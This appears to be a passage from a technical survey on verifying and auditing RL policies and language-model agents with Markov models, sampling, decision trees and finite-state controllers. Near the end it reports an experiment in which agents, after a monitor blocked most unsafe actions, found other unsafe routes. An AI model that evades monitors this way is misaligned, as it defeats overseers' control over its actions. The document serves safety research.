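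For the robot, two of the eight strategies violate the bound, so ten random attempts miss both with a probability of about 0.75¹⁰ = 0.06. If a violation instead requires the right choice between two actions in each of 40 states, only one strategy in 2⁴⁰ makes all the right choices. Trying all 2³² strategy numbers would find such a strategy with a probability of about 1 in 256, and D'Argenio and colleagues tried fewer than 10,000 in each experiment. They point out that the best strategy may always be among those not tried, and that calculating the probability of this essentially means solving the original problem.

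Trying many strategies also creates false alarms. Among 1,000 95% confidence intervals, about 50 will be wrong, and the strategy that looks worst probably had unlucky runs. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among the strategies and retest the selected ones with fresh runs.

The study looks at trade-offs between several goals, such as finding treasure quickly and finding a lot of it. The last column gives the factor by which the results would have to improve to match the best possible trade-offs, so 1 is perfect. Ranges cover the settings tested.

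| Benchmark | States | Exhaustive model checking | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure, small | 2,400 | 0.4 s | 1.7 to 3.5 s | 1.02 to 1.34 |
| Deep sea treasure, large | 26.1 million | over an hour | 2.5 to 28 s | 1.71 to 3.08 |
| Breakable bottles, large | 40.6 million | over an hour | 9.8 to 28 s | 43.5 to 117 |
| Fruit tree, two goals, large | about 2.7 billion | over an hour | 2.7 to 11 s | unknown |
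| Resource gathering | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 minutes | no result |

The number of states does not determine how hard the search is. Sampling handled billions of states in seconds but failed on a model with a few thousand states, which exhaustive model checking solved immediately.

Hashing also works only if states recur. In a continuous system, hashing two almost identical speeds would give unrelated actions, so the strategy would in effect choose at random. One would have to hash a cell of the state space or a latent state instead of the exact state.

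### What a tree can still explain

A decision tree tests features of the state. For a car with a known speed and distance, the test "speed > 20" is as readable in a continuous model as in a finite one. In a latent model, a test such as "bit 7 = 1" has no clear meaning by itself. The bits reserved for labels keep their meaning, and the decoder can show typical inputs for a latent state, but one leaf may cover thousands of latent states whose inputs look quite different. The unnamed features in Qian and colleagues' study of Ms. Pac-Man present the same difficulty.

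A strategy found by hashing makes arbitrary choices wherever the choice is irrelevant, and an exact tree would have to reproduce all of them, so weighting by importance is essential. This weighting requires only runs that end in the bad state, not transition probabilities, so an auditor can also apply it to a learned policy in a simulator, although collecting the runs is slow if failures are rare. Agency is harder to obtain because it depends on the best and worst strategies from each state.

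Confirming a violation is much easier than confirming safety. Suppose an auditor learns a latent model, finds a violating strategy in it and summarises the strategy as a tree. The model may be wrong, but the auditor can run the tree in the simulator. If 200 of 1,000 fresh runs crash, the tree's crash probability is very unlikely to be within a bound of 0.15, however inaccurate the latent model is. The tree is then a statistical counterexample for the simulator. If too few runs crash, the auditor has learned only that this strategy fails to violate the bound.

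### Partial observation and memory

A policy that observes only part of the state may benefit from using past observations. The usual model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the policy receives an observation that several states may share. The policy can then depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that such a policy induces an infinite Markov chain, because each state of the system must be paired with its history.

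The chain becomes finite if the policy has finite memory. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes, and its current node and the observation determine its action and next node. Pairs of a POMDP state and a node form the states of an ordinary Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse in polynomial time. In an example by Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot on a grid of 12 cells sees only the colour of its cell. A controller with four nodes moves it right three times and then back and forth between two safe cells. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the robot reaches the safe cells as planned with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The chain has at most 12 × 4 = 48 states.

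The three-position robot needs even less memory. If it cannot see its position but remembers whether it has moved, the controller "slow at first, fast afterwards" behaves exactly like the policy slow, fast, fast and crashes with probability 0.04. A tree with the single test "has moved" describes this controller fully. The test is easy to understand because the memory has a descriptive name, unlike the numbered memory states in some trees from dtControl2+ε.

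Limited information also restricts the violating strategies. With this one bit of memory, the robot's worst strategy is to go fast every time, which gives a crash probability of 0.20. It cannot carry out fast, fast, slow, because it cannot tell position 1 from position 2. A bound of 0.205 therefore fails in the ordinary MDP but holds for every strategy this robot could follow. A proof of safety for the ordinary MDP also applies to policies with less information, but a counterexample may depend on information unavailable to them.

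Searching directly among strategies that see only observations is much harder. No algorithm can decide in every case whether one of them keeps the system safe with a probability above a given threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any such strategy meets the threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Their program proposes controllers based on the output of a sampling planner, checks each one with Storm, and uses the failed runs to correct it. A controller that passes the check is guaranteed to meet the threshold, but the program may never find one.

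An auditor usually receives a trained network, whose memory may be a list of real numbers. The auditor can extract a finite-state controller from the network, but Chakraborty and colleagues note that existing extraction methods give no formal guarantees. A model checker's result then holds for the extracted controller, and the auditor still has to find out how often the network behaves differently.

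### Language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, many of which work as agents that call tools, edit files and browse the web. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines the state of such an agent as its prior interaction history, and an action as a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. With this definition, the agent's choice depends only on the current state. But the history grows with every step, so no state recurs within a run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of ten tokens. The developer can read the model's token probabilities, but not the probabilities with which users and websites respond. Gross and colleagues avoided these problems by putting language models into small finite MDPs and showing them only the current state.

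Work outside such settings is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only one used Markov chains or MDPs. Fifteen included a check before the agent acted, and most of these required a finite workflow specified in advance.

#### Tokens as states

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker et al., 2026) builds a Markov chain from the sequence model. Each state is the text produced so far, and each transition adds one token with the probability the model assigns to it. Because the text only grows, the chain has no loops, and PRISM can compute the probability of an undesirable output in a single backward pass. The method prunes transitions to keep the chain small and later restores those with the highest impact. It can also extract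 counterexamples when an output violates the requirement.

Each chain covers one input, and Spieker et al. combine the results over a population of inputs. The check therefore covers the model's replies to those inputs but not its interaction with an environment, where most of an agent's risk arises. A counterexample here consists of probable texts rather than decisions that a tree could group.

#### Chains fitted to recorded runs

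*ProbGuard* by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) is the only study in the review that used Markov chains. It replaces the history with a few true-or-false statements chosen by an expert, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state. The program counts transitions between these states in recorded runs, turns the counts into probabilities and uses PRISM to compute the chance that the agent will remain safe. If that chance falls below a threshold, the program adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

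In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without them. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. These results show that the warnings are useful, but not that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which the estimate is probably close to the truth. The condition assumes that a true Markov chain over the chosen states exists, so that the next state depends only on the current answers. This assumption can fail in their own example, where an agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the expert does not include the time spent outside, the model gives the same risk after one minute as after nine.

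Even if the assumption holds, the condition can demand far too much data. It depends on how strongly small errors in the transition probabilities affect the result. In driving scenarios, this factor was between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Inserting 10⁷ into the formula gives more than 10¹⁵ visits to each state, for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario and state that this is well below what certification needs. (The driving system was not a language model. They included it to show that the method does not depend on how the agent chooses.)

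With little data, the estimate also depends on a correction for unobserved transitions. The program adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible. If a state has three possible successors, one of them an accident, and the agent has visited it ten times without an accident, the estimated probability of an accident is 1/13, or about 0.077. This estimate is cautious, but it is above zero only because of the correction.

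Other researchers use even simpler states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain whose states are labels for reasoning, tool use and observation, and computes the probability that the agent succeeds before it fails. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small machines that record which step directly follows which, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Such a machine does not record how a run reached a step. Suppose one agent logs in, reads a file and sends a report, while another enters as a guest, reads a file and stops. A machine built from these two runs also allows a guest to read the file and send a report, which neither agent did.

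A tree over an expert's statements would be easy to read. It could show that risk is high when the stove is on and the agent is outside the kitchen. But these chains contain no choices, because they describe one agent's behaviour in one set of tasks. The tree could therefore show where accidents become likely, but not which decision to change. Finding that decision would require runs that also record the agent's actions and the results of trying different ones.

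#### Checking tool calls, and whole runs

One can also check the agent's actions as they occur, without modelling the agent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy when the detectors involved are unreliable. Suppose private data leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses it with probability 0.1. The probability of a leak is 0.01 if the misses are independent, but can be as high as 0.1 if both detectors have the same blind spot. The paper's bound allows for any such correlation, so it is sound as long as the assumed error rates are correct.

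Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee a safe result. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

Statistical model checking can still be used, because it treats the agent as a black box. If each task takes an hour, 30,000 runs take about 3.4 years without parallel runs. The result applies only to the tested version of the agent and the tested mix of tasks. If an attacker chooses the inputs, the auditor must again search for the worst case.

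The test environment also has to match the real one. Dantas and colleagues point out that most studies use static or sandboxed tasks, while real deployments are open-ended.
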